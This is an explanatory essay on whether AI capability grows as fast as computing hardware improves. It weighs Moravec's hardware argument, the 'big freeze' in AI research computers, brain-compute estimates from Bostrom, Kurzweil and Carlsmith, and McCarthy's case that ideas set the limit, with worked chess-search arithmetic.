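# Does AI capability grow as fast as computing hardware improves?

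## What the claim says and how it could be tested

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about how much of their progress comes from cheaper and faster computers. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a bold answer in 1976 and returned to it in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), where he wrote that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. If the same holds for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does most intellectual work about as well as a typical person, its capability would keep rising at the rate of hardware progress.

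The claim has three parts. The first is that hardware improves exponentially, that is, by the same factor in every equal period. The second is that AI systems receive that improvement, and the third is that their performance rises in step with it. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true.

Chip progress could slow down, which would break the chain at the start. By Moravec's own account, the link between hardware and AI systems has already failed once. AI pioneers in 1960 had machines that ran about a million instructions per second, and the typical AI workstation of 1990 ran no faster, although computers in general had improved enormously. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether the hardware that counts is the median researcher's or the fastest machine that anyone in the field could use. Anyone testing the claim has to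 settle this first, because the two can diverge for decades. The compute used for AI can also grow faster than chips improve, when developers spend more each year.

Hanson also questioned the last step of the argument. Progress in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had tracked the speed of machines, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought processor speed limited progress there. They chose problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, faster processors give no particular reason to expect progress on those problems.

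### What the hardware figures count

Moravec measured computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary command to a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. AI research now mostly counts floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal part. The EU AI Act's legal definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, also includes assignments of such numbers. The total number of FLOP is usually called "compute", while FLOP per second is a rate. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day.

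These units allow only rough comparisons between machines of different designs. Anders Sandberg, another commentator on Moravec's paper, objected that a MIPS figure depends heavily on the benchmark and the chip architecture. Moravec replied that the test suites he used usually agreed to within a factor of two. That much disagreement is tolerable when measuring growth by factors of thousands.

Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip, though people often take it for a law about speed. WikiChip, a reference site on semiconductors, warns against reading it as a law about performance or clock frequency. According to the Computer History Museum, Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964 and projected in 1965 that the number of components would double every 12 months, reaching 65,000 per chip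 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. A third version, with a doubling every 18 months, also circulates. Over twenty years, doubling every 12 months multiplies the starting figure by about a million, every 18 months by about 10,000, and every two years by 1,024. The claim that AI "follows Moore's law" therefore means very little unless it specifies the quantity and the doubling time. For AI, price-performance, the calculations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, is a more informative quantity than component count.

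A computer's speed can also mean two things. Throughput is the number of calculations the whole machine completes per second, and adding chips that work in parallel can raise it. Serial speed is how quickly the machine completes a sequence of steps in which each step needs the result of the last. Adding parallel chips doesn't raise serial speed, just as ten ovens bake ten times as many loaves in an hour as one oven but don't finish any loaf sooner.

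The classic argument for why this matters comes from Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. About 40 percent of the instructions in production runs, Amdahl (1967) observed, went on housekeeping with data, and this work appeared to be sequential. A machine built for a single purpose might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third. Amdahl concluded that the overhead alone would hold throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate, however much parallel hardware an engineer added. His paper contained no equation. The formula that people now call Amdahl's law appears in the work of a critic, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*:

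Speedup = 1 / (s + p/N)

Here s is the fraction of the work that must run serially, p is the remaining fraction (so s + p = 1), and N is the number of processors. If one tenth of a job is serial, ten processors finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred processors 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand processors 9.9 times as fast. However many processors are used, the speedup stays below 1/s, which is ten in this case.

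Gustafson, who worked on parallel machines at Sandia National Laboratories, accepted Amdahl's algebra but disputed the assumption that a problem stays the same size as processors are added. He argued that hardly anyone outside academic research works that way. Engineers with a bigger machine use a finer grid or more time steps, which mostly expands the parallel part of the job. He reported three engineering programs with serial fractions between 0.4 and 0.8 percent. Amdahl's formula would allow them speedups of roughly 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors, but they reached 1,016 to 1,021 when the problem was scaled up to fit the machine. Gustafson's measure gives how much larger a job fits into the same time, whereas Amdahl's formula gives how much sooner a given job finishes.

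Communication between processors can use up the gain before either calculation applies. In his replies to Hanson, Moravec recalled trying in 1992 to fit a robot's mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. He tried half a dozen arrangements but never got more than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop workstation delivered 20.

Better hardware can affect AI both when a model is trained and when it is used. A developer uses training compute once, to produce a model, while whoever runs the model uses inference compute each time it works on a task. Moravec described this arrangement for robots in 1998. Large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, would do the learning, and the makers would copy the result into many robots with modest processors. A larger training run produces a different model, while more inference compute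 lets people run an existing model in more copies, at higher speed, or for longer on each problem. Evidence about one of these effects does not automatically apply to the other.

### What "capability grows" can mean

Capability growth could mean that the same system does more work per hour. In that sense the claim is close to true by definition, because an operator with twice the hardware can run two copies, as long as there is enough separate work to keep both busy. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, considers what happens if the trends of the past decade last another ten years. Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms, would grow ten-billion-fold. For every AI instance that can run today, ten billion could run then, which is more than the number of people alive.

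Faster hardware may make previously infeasible tasks feasible. In an example from Moravec's survey of computer vision, programs of the 1990s could pick out three-dimensional objects in a cluttered bin, but took about an hour on a 10-MIPS machine. At 10,000 MIPS, the same job takes under four seconds. The output is no better, but it arrives soon enough for a robot to use. *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017), by the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, lists new tasks of this kind separately from better performance on old ones, and leaves open how much they matter.

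Capability growth can also mean better answers, such as a stronger chess move or a sound proof in place of a flawed one. Running more copies of a system does not guarantee this kind of growth, because a thousand copies of a system that cannot find a proof may be no closer to finding it than one. Most of the disagreement is about this kind of growth and about the new tasks that require better answers as well as more speed.

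AI Impacts described a clean test, in which researchers would measure a general AI's performance on some amount of hardware, then run approximately the same algorithms on more hardware and measure how its performance changes. Historical data seldom allow this comparison because programmers were improving their methods while engineers were improving the machines. Seeing performance and hardware improve together is therefore not enough to determine how much each kind of improvement contributed.

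### Three kinds of returns

The effect of hardware improvements on performance depends on the curve relating performance, P, to compute, C. If returns are linear, P = kC for some constant k, and doubling compute doubles performance. If returns follow a power law, P = kC^a for some fixed exponent a. With a = 1/2, performance grows as the square root of compute, so doubling performance takes four times the compute. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of compute adds the same amount to performance. The table applies each of these to hardware that doubles every two years, with every column except the last starting at 1.

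| Years | Hardware | Output, linear returns | Output, square-root returns | Output, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | starting level |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 step up |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 steps up |
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 5.7 | 5 steps up |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 32 | 10 steps up |

The claim is true as stated only if returns are linear. With square-root returns, output still grows exponentially, but it doubles every four years while hardware doubles every two. In general, if output is proportional to hardware raised to the power a, it doubles every 2/a years, so it grows faster than hardware when a is above 1. With logarithmic returns, exponential growth in hardware produces linear growth in output. Each doubling of hardware adds one equal step, so the first ten steps take twenty years and require 1,024 times the starting hardware. The next ten require another factor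 of 1,024, or about a million times the starting amount in all.

### Why the unit can decide the answer

Whether growth looks exponential or steady depends on what the vertical axis measures. AI Impacts illustrated this with a hypothetical case in which every doubling of hardware adds twenty IQ points. Measured in IQ, those are logarithmic returns, the slow column of the table, and AI falls far behind its hardware. But if a mind twenty points above the smartest human could succeed in fields of science where thousands of researchers have failed, the same doubling would produce explosive growth in discoveries, and by that measure the same AI would move far ahead of its hardware.

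Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made a claim of the same form about real systems. In *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025), he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, while the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". The two claims are compatible, but he offered no measurements of that value in the post, and he heads a company that depends on investors believing the second claim.

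The ambiguity is partly mathematical. If a score rises by one point with each doubling of compute, then 2 raised to the power of that score is exactly proportional to compute, so changing the scale turns logarithmic returns into linear ones. Hours of work saved or problems solved are less open to this problem because they have a real zero, which makes "twice as much" meaningful. IQ places people relative to a population, and an IQ of 200 is not twice an IQ of 100 in any useful sense. A percentage score on an exam cannot grow exponentially for long, even if the system keeps improving, because it stops at 100.

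No single unit for measuring AI capability suits every purpose. AI Impacts concluded that the question has to be how extra hardware affects the metrics that matter to us. These metrics differ between an employer who pays for finished work and a scientist who is waiting for one hard result. A fair test therefore requires choosing the unit before looking at the data, because someone who chose it afterwards could get either answer.

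### The open question and four answers to it

Genewein and colleagues describe two possibilities. If diminishing returns mean that effective compute must grow exponentially to keep new capabilities growing linearly, progress will be slow. If new capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute, they will grow exponentially. They think a definitive answer is impossible and allow for anything in between, which would include the square-root column of the table.

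Their branches concern effective compute, however, while Moravec's claim concerns hardware. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Better hardware accounts for a factor of only about 1.5, and larger budgets and better algorithms account for the rest. If a system's capability grew in proportion to effective compute, it would grow much faster than hardware improves, so the exponential branch could be right even if Moravec's claim about pace is wrong.

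There are roughly four views on the question. Moravec thinks that all three links hold and that capability keeps pace with the hardware researchers can get. A second view is that ideas set the limit. John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser, thought existing computers were sufficient and joked that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins", as Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). A third group expects logarithmic returns, with exponential growth in hardware producing only steady gains in capability, though those gains could be very valuable. A fourth expects AI to outrun the hardware trend, because systems that can do AI research would improve the algorithms and chips their successors run on, and each improvement would bring the next one sooner.

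## The case that capability keeps pace with hardware

*The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) claimed that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times less powerful than an intelligent nervous system. Moravec thought this shortage of computing power slowed researchers down and also pushed them towards the wrong problems. He also thought most of them had stopped talking about it, partly because they feared funders would decide AI was impractical.

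### Why power should come first

Moravec's first evidence came from animals. Octopuses and squid evolved large brains and image-forming eyes separately from vertebrates, and he described a filmed octopus that worked out how to pull the cork from a bowl to reach the lobster inside. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago, yet most birds beat every mammal except the higher primates on some learning tests, using forebrain regions that mammals lack. If intelligence evolved several times, by trial and error and from different starting points, engineers have some reason to think they can produce it too. In his account, the cleverest animals all had large nervous systems. A slug has about a thousand neurons and a bee about a million. Image-forming vision takes about a billion, and animals near the human level have around a hundred billion.

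But brain size can't be the whole explanation. By Moravec's own figures, killer whales have brains seven times the size of ours, and he guessed that humans were not individually the most intelligent animals. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) accepted most of Moravec's argument but disagreed about whales and dolphins. They have larger cortices than humans but lack human-level language and abstract thought, so a large cortex is apparently not enough. He supposed that some fairly simple difference in brain structure explained the rest of the gap.

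Moravec also compared AI with powered flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Flying is very hard with a weak engine, as in Langley's steam-powered aircraft, but with a strong enough one even a shingle will fly. Once engineers had some bad aeroplanes to learn from, they could refine the wings. Moravec wanted AI researchers to work in the same order, getting something clumsy running on a powerful machine before trying to make it efficient.

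Moravec believed that AI researchers in 1976 already had brute-force methods for most problems but no machine that could run them. They therefore had to look for methods that needed less computation, even where they had no evidence that such methods existed. He expected this search to be slow because finding the best arrangement of a set of components usually means examining a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of components. Building in stages, from small assemblies to larger ones, is much quicker, but the result uses more parts than the best design would. A designer with plenty of computing power can accept that waste, but one with too little has to look for something close to the best design, which takes far longer and may not succeed.

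Much of this argument assumes that the brute-force methods existed. That was plausible for searching the possible moves in a game, but much less obvious for understanding a story. McCarthy, for one, thought the field lacked fundamental ideas rather than fast machines.

### Human vision against a PDP-10

To put a number on the shortage, Moravec compared human vision with the PDP-10, the computer on which most AI research of the 1970s ran. His unit was one simple operation applied to every point of a million-point image. Such an operation might subtract the average brightness of the surrounding area from each point, which brings out edges. He reasoned as follows:

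- The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so the eye delivers roughly a million-point image.
- The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, so it can apply a thousand operations to each image.
- The eye handles about ten images a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second.
- A PDP-10 running carefully hand-written code took at least ten seconds to apply one operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points. That is a sixteenth of a million points, so a full image would take 160 seconds.

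The PDP-10 was therefore too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec then reasoned that a general-purpose computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, so he divided by ten and rounded down to about 100,000 PDP-10s to match one person's vision. Programs in interpreted Lisp, which was easier to write in but slower to run, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines.

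Moravec used a cruder method for the whole brain. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to switch once a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits of possible change per second. He rated the PDP-10 at no more than about 10 million bits per second in practice, and put the gap at a factor of roughly a million. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because one covers only vision and the other the whole brain. He admitted that the data were scanty.

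He expected the gap to close quickly. The price of an electronic component had fallen tenfold every five years, and he thought the microprocessor boom would cut it a hundredfold in the next five years and another tenfold in the five after that. A machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 already cost about $1,000 in parts, so a million of them would cost a billion dollars. He estimated that the same computing power would cost a million dollars by 1986.

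That forecast failed badly. By Moravec's later figures, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in a cheap personal computer in 1990, and a PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS. A million dollars therefore bought the computing power of about a thousand PDP-10s, a thousandth of what he had predicted for 1986.

In the 1976 essay, Moravec also called AI's results "embarrassingly sparse", even though computers had been improving tenfold every five years since the field's early days. This was awkward for his argument, because if capability follows hardware, it should have been rising all along. He explained at the time that the machines were still so far below what was needed that the improvement hardly showed, but by 1998 he had a different explanation.

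### The retina as a measuring rod

In the 1998 paper, Moravec pointed to thirty years of computer vision. Programs could track a white line at 1 MIPS and follow a complicated grey patch at 10 MIPS, as smart bombs did. At 100 MIPS a vehicle could follow a road, and he expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. Reading machines had improved similarly. Good programs for reading printed text appeared as ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and they used hand-built detectors for the parts of letters. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared after computers passed 100 MIPS.

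Each step in the vision series takes ten times the computing power of the one before, so capability counted in steps grows only logarithmically with computing power. Moravec preferred to rate a machine by the size of the nervous system it could imitate, which ranked a 100-MIPS robot with a housefly. On that scale, capability rises in direct proportion to MIPS, but only because he converted between nervous system size and MIPS at a fixed rate.

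He based the conversion on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. He found some support in computer chess, where Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, although the figures agree only if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to the game.

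In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along. The resulting estimate of 100 million MIPS also assumes very good software. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it comes to 1,000 instructions per neuron per second, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. The estimate applies to efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of a thousand neurons without modelling each one.

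Hans Moravec thought machines with humanlike abilities would make economic sense once the computers running them cost about $1,000, and he expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. High-end personal computers ran at about 1,000 MIPS in 2000, so they needed to become 100,000 times faster, which takes between 16 and 17 doublings. They would get there in 2017 if speed doubled every year, and in 2025 if it doubled every 18 months. Even at the pre-1980s pace of one doubling every two years, they would get there in 2033.

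### The big freeze

Moravec later explained the early disappointments by saying that the computers running AI programs had not become any more powerful. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) describes what had happened to research budgets. The table combines his prices with the machines he named elsewhere.

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | supercomputers of the day | $10,000,000 | under 1 MIPS |
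| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1,000,000 | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | minicomputers such as the VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | workstations such as the Sun-3 | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990s | personal computers | a few thousand dollars | 10 MIPS by 1993, over 100 by 1997 |

Until 1990, the number of research groups grew and the money for each machine shrank, which offset the whole gain in computing per dollar. After that, machine prices could not fall much further, so better hardware began to give each researcher a faster machine. The computing power available to individual programs then doubled every year, and within a decade computers were transcribing speech, translating, and driving vehicles across the country.

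Moravec treated this as evidence because it resembles an unplanned experiment. For thirty years the computing power available to AI programs stayed flat and, by his account, so did their results. The results improved when computing power increased. A few applications had access to large machines throughout, and he thought they had done much better. He named chess, oil exploration and the analysis of spy-satellite images, but added that the last two were closely held secrets, so outsiders could examine only chess.

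A proof from 1996 shows how the freeze could have blocked progress. EQP, a theorem-proving program at Argonne National Laboratory, ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years. Few researchers would have started it, and without it they would not have learned that the method worked.

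The freeze has other possible explanations. In Moravec's own history, early reasoning and translation programs had already disappointed people by 1960, and the field looked still less promising by 1970, when military funding also fell. Poor results were therefore a cause of weak hardware as well as a possible effect of it. Methods were also changing in the 1990s. Sphinx II, the Carnegie Mellon speech recogniser of 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers, data that earlier programs lacked. Moravec could fairly reply that learning from so much speech takes a fast computer, but the data and the learning method contributed too.

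Moravec's own robots only partly fit the claim that capability keeps pace with hardware. Around 1970 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot controlled by a mainframe, could follow a white line. By 1980, with a slightly faster computer and a more complex program, it could map an obstacle course by stereo vision and find a way through, although it took five hours to travel 30 metres. It gained this ability during the freeze in computing power available to AI research, mostly through better programming. Moravec also recounted that in 1992 his laboratory found tricks that reduced the computation needed for three-dimensional mapping a hundredfold. Hardware that doubled in speed every year would have taken more than six years to produce the same gain.

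The hardware freeze makes it hard to argue that AI failed only because it lacked ideas, since nobody had tried many of the ideas at adequate scale. It is much weaker evidence about how fast capability grows as hardware improves. Results that were flat when hardware was flat and rose when hardware rose would fit linear returns, but they would fit square-root or logarithmic returns equally well.

### What others built on the argument

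Bostrom used the freeze against people who took AI's poor record as a guide to its future. On his view AI could not have succeeded in the 1970s whatever researchers did, and the cause of the failure was about to disappear. He took Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as a lower estimate for the brain and added an upper one:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 10^17 operations per second

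The exact product is 2.5 × 10^17. With a doubling time of 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer for comparable machines. He was not very concerned about errors in the brain estimate, because hardware growth would make up for a tenfold underestimate in three to five years.

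Bostrom also proposed creating the software by copying how the brain learns. The auditory cortex of newborn ferrets became sensitive to visual features when experimenters rerouted visual signals into it. He took this and similar findings to mean that the cortex starts out as a fairly general learning device with only a few learning rules, so programmers would not have to copy a vast inborn design. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough to make this possible by about 2012. After that, faster hardware alone would improve AI, since a human-level system moved to a computer twice as fast would think twice as fast. He called the eventual result "weak superintelligence", a mind with about the same abilities as a human brain but much faster.

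In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001, so growth was faster than exponential. The growth began long before computer chips, and continued through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil expected chip miniaturisation to run out by 2019 and another technology to take its place. He thought growth accelerated because engineers use each generation of tools to make the next and because success attracts more money. He was more guarded about software, noting in Edge's *The Singularity* that many observers accepted that the hardware would come but that software was more controversial.

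Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training systems by trial, error and reward), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. In an American military research competition on speech recognition in the 1970s, statistical programs that did much more calculation beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced their hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes with neural networks, which learn their own. The game of Go followed chess about twenty years later, when programs that searched through moves and learned by playing themselves overtook those with built-in expertise.

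Sutton also explained why researchers keep repeating the mistake. Computing power barely changes during a typical project, so built-in knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program, and it does help for a while. A few years later much more computation is available, but the program can't use it. A hand-coded program on a faster machine gives the same answers sooner, whereas a program that searches or learns can give better ones. Moravec's claim therefore holds only if the method can use extra computation to improve its answers.

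However, Sutton did not say how fast capability grows with computation. One method can beat another at every level of computation while both improve slowly. He also chose his examples after their outcomes were known, and by his own description modern vision networks keep some built-in structure, notably convolution, which applies the same small detector all over an image. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and others rejected the lesson.

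Albanie, who now works on testing AI systems, named this line of thought the "Compute Theory of Everything" in *Reflections on 2025*, written at the end of that year. At Oxford, he spent months designing computer vision networks by hand, until a simple system trained with vastly more compute did better in early 2021. He read Moravec's papers later. He concluded that if Moravec is right, AI is nowhere near a plateau, because the hardware due in the next few years will dwarf the clusters of 2025.

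One convert's experience is weak evidence, but Albanie also cited a measurement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is called the model's time horizon. Albanie reported that the longest time horizon rose from about 5 minutes in early 2024 to 4 hours 49 minutes by late 2025, with wide error margins. That is nearly a sixtyfold increase in about two years. Hardware improving by half each year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues give, would little more than double in that time, so something besides better chips must have contributed. Moravec's wording allows for growing budgets as one contribution, because he wrote about the hardware that researchers get access to. Growing budgets add to the progress of hardware, just as shrinking budgets cancelled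 it during the freeze.

### Checking the forecast

Moravec's forecast for the 2020s can be tested by comparing the computing power $1,000 buys with the amount needed to match the brain. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, converted his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain into about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, but warned that the two units aren't directly comparable.

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, reports that the V100, a processor widely used for AI, then cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP per second. At that price, $1,000 bought 10^13 FLOP per second, a third of Moravec's requirement. If hardware kept improving by a factor of 1.5 a year, $1,000 would have bought enough by about 2023 and would buy roughly 10^14 in 2026. This estimate is extrapolated rather than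 based on current prices, uses the chip's peak speed, and leaves out the rest of the computer. Even so, the 1998 forecast looks about right by its own standard, which is impressive for a prediction made more than twenty years ahead.

The standard is the weaker part of the argument. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. He put the probability that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 percent. His preferred method counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thought neurons most plausibly fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, far below the 100 that Bostrom had assumed. That gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal and a comparable amount for determining when each neuron fires, which gives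 a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

Carlsmith also re-examined the retina and found that it does more than Moravec assumed. Besides detecting edges and motion, it can anticipate movement, adapt to changes in lighting, and signal when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure, though they may use far more than necessary. Scaling up to the whole brain is also imprecise, because the multiplier ranges from a thousand to a million depending on whether one compares weight, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

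The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters. It starts from 10^13 FLOP per second for $1,000 in 2020 and assumes this improves by a factor of 1.5 a year. The figure for *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* comes from the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. It treats all the units as equivalent.

| Estimate of the brain | Calculations per second | Shortfall of $1,000 of hardware in 2020 | Year in which $1,000 is enough |
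|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, as Grace converted it | 3 × 10^13 | 3 times | 2023 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 100 times | 2031 |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* | 10^16 | 1,000 times | 2037 |
| Bostrom, upper estimate | 10^17 | 10,000 times | 2043 |

Kurzweil had expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. Hardware would have had to improve a thousandfold in three years to meet that date. Bostrom's dates, which were for supercomputers, were more accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10^14 by 2005, and by 2020 Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, ran at 4 × 10^17.

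### From enough hardware to working software

Blue Gene/L is also the clearest example of how little a correct hardware forecast can prove about AI capability. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom recorded that computers had overtaken Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. In 2008 he added that he put the chance of superintelligence arriving by 2033 at less than 50 percent. Moravec had predicted in 1998 that nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when ordinary people were so much cheaper. That is a reasonable defence, but it means that passing the threshold could not test his claim until that much computing power became cheap.

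Moravec's forecasts for robots are easier to check. He argued in 2000 that because natural intelligence evolved in small steps, engineers could build up artificial intelligence the same way, without great theories or insights. He expected that perhaps by 2010 a robot with 5,000 MIPS and a mind like a lizard's would do almost any simple chore it was programmed for. At one doubling every two years, a high-end personal computer would have gone from 1,000 MIPS in 2000 to about 32,000 in 2010. No robot on sale in 2010 came close to his description. Either such chores need much more computing power than he thought, or a lack of computing power was not the main obstacle.

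Bostrom noticed a further problem with the low estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. The estimate assumes that programs can reproduce the work of a thousand neurons without simulating each one. If engineers can learn to write such programs only by first building a whole artificial brain, they will need the larger amount of hardware to build it, and the smaller amount will be enough only afterwards.

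Such estimates also cover only the hardware needed to run a mind, and training one means running it many times. Carlsmith pointed out that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played about 5 million games against itself. Suppose a system needed to run for the equivalent of thirty years to learn what an adult knows. To train it in three months, a developer would need 120 times the hardware that runs it, even if the work divided perfectly among the machines.

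AI could also match people at many tasks before the hardware date. Carlsmith compared his task to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only bridge already built. A careful count shows that some number is enough, but a better design might use far fewer. Likewise, AI could need less computation than the brain uses, or still fall short of people with much more.

Training gives the hardware view a better explanation of where software will come from than Moravec had in 1976. As Carlsmith put it, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. Cheaper computing therefore lowers the cost of creating the program as well as running it, and Sutton's winning methods used computing in the same way. But people still have to find a learning method that keeps improving as compute grows, and hardware price trends can't predict when they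 will.

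## The case that ideas set the limit, not computing speed

John McCarthy responded to Moravec's essay the year it was written, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (file dated 29 May 1976). He shared Moravec's general optimism about AI but doubted the essay's conclusions.

### Sufficient, necessary or convenient

McCarthy denied that more computing power would be sufficient. He wrote that nobody could guarantee that AI researchers' existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence or vision, even on machines a billion times as powerful, which was a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also denied that more power was necessary, because he thought the computers of 1976 could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, with good enough programs. But he accepted that it might be convenient, because the shortest path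 to AI could well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

Only the claim about necessity directly contradicts the hardware view, since Moravec never supposed that a fast machine would think without a program. But McCarthy also called it "simply false" that brute-force methods were already known for most AI problems.

McCarthy used Moravec's figures to argue that ideas, not computing speed, set the limit. At 160 seconds per operation and a thousand operations per image, one PDP-10 should fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. McCarthy observed that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 would take under nine hours, so if a brute-force solution to vision existed, someone could demonstrate it on one picture overnight.

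This is a good argument that the methods weren't already known, but a weaker argument that speed didn't matter, because researchers rarely get a program right the first time. Trying a thousand versions on one picture would have taken a KL-10 a year, and a method that learns from examples needs far more than one picture.

Events since then support McCarthy's view that computing power isn't sufficient by itself and Moravec's view that more of it makes the work easier. Today's language models use designs that nobody had in 1976, such as the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. They also take an enormous amount of computing to train. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to the essayist Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). A PDP-10, which ran at roughly a million operations a second, would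 need about three billion years to do that. McCarthy could still be right that some other program would have worked on the machines he had, though nobody has found one.

### What brute force buys

Chess shows why a very large increase in speed may achieve little without a better method. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves. A program that examines every line of play therefore has to look at 35 positions to see one move ahead, 35 × 35 = 1,225 to see two, and 35^d to see d moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move. A faster machine extends the search by

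extra moves = log(speed-up) / log(35)

A thousandfold speed-up gives 1.9 extra moves. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, each extra move takes just over ten years.

A better search method can do much more. Alpha-beta pruning stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already checked. It returns the same answer as the full search. In the ideal case, where the program tries the best moves first, it examines only about 35^(d/2) positions to search d moves ahead, instead of 35^d, so the same machine can search twice as deep in the same time.

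| Speed-up of the machine | Extra moves, full search | Extra moves, ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 million times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 1 billion times | 5.8 | 11.7 |

A full search eight moves deep covers about 2.3 trillion positions. With ideal pruning, the same effort reaches sixteen moves. Reaching that depth by full search would require a machine 2.3 trillion times as fast, far more than McCarthy's billion-fold increase.

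Pruning also becomes more valuable as better hardware allows deeper searches. It cuts the work by a factor of 35 at a depth of two moves, and by a factor of 1.5 million at eight. Because the programmer's and the hardware engineer's contributions multiply each other, it makes little sense to ask what share of a deep search each is responsible for.

Genewein and colleagues think this lesson applies well beyond chess. They write that giving a brute-force search more compute fails in virtually every realistic domain, and that breakthroughs have come from searching more efficiently. Some methods start with better assumptions about where to look. Others use simplified models that reduce the number of possibilities, or learn to estimate how good a position is without playing it out.

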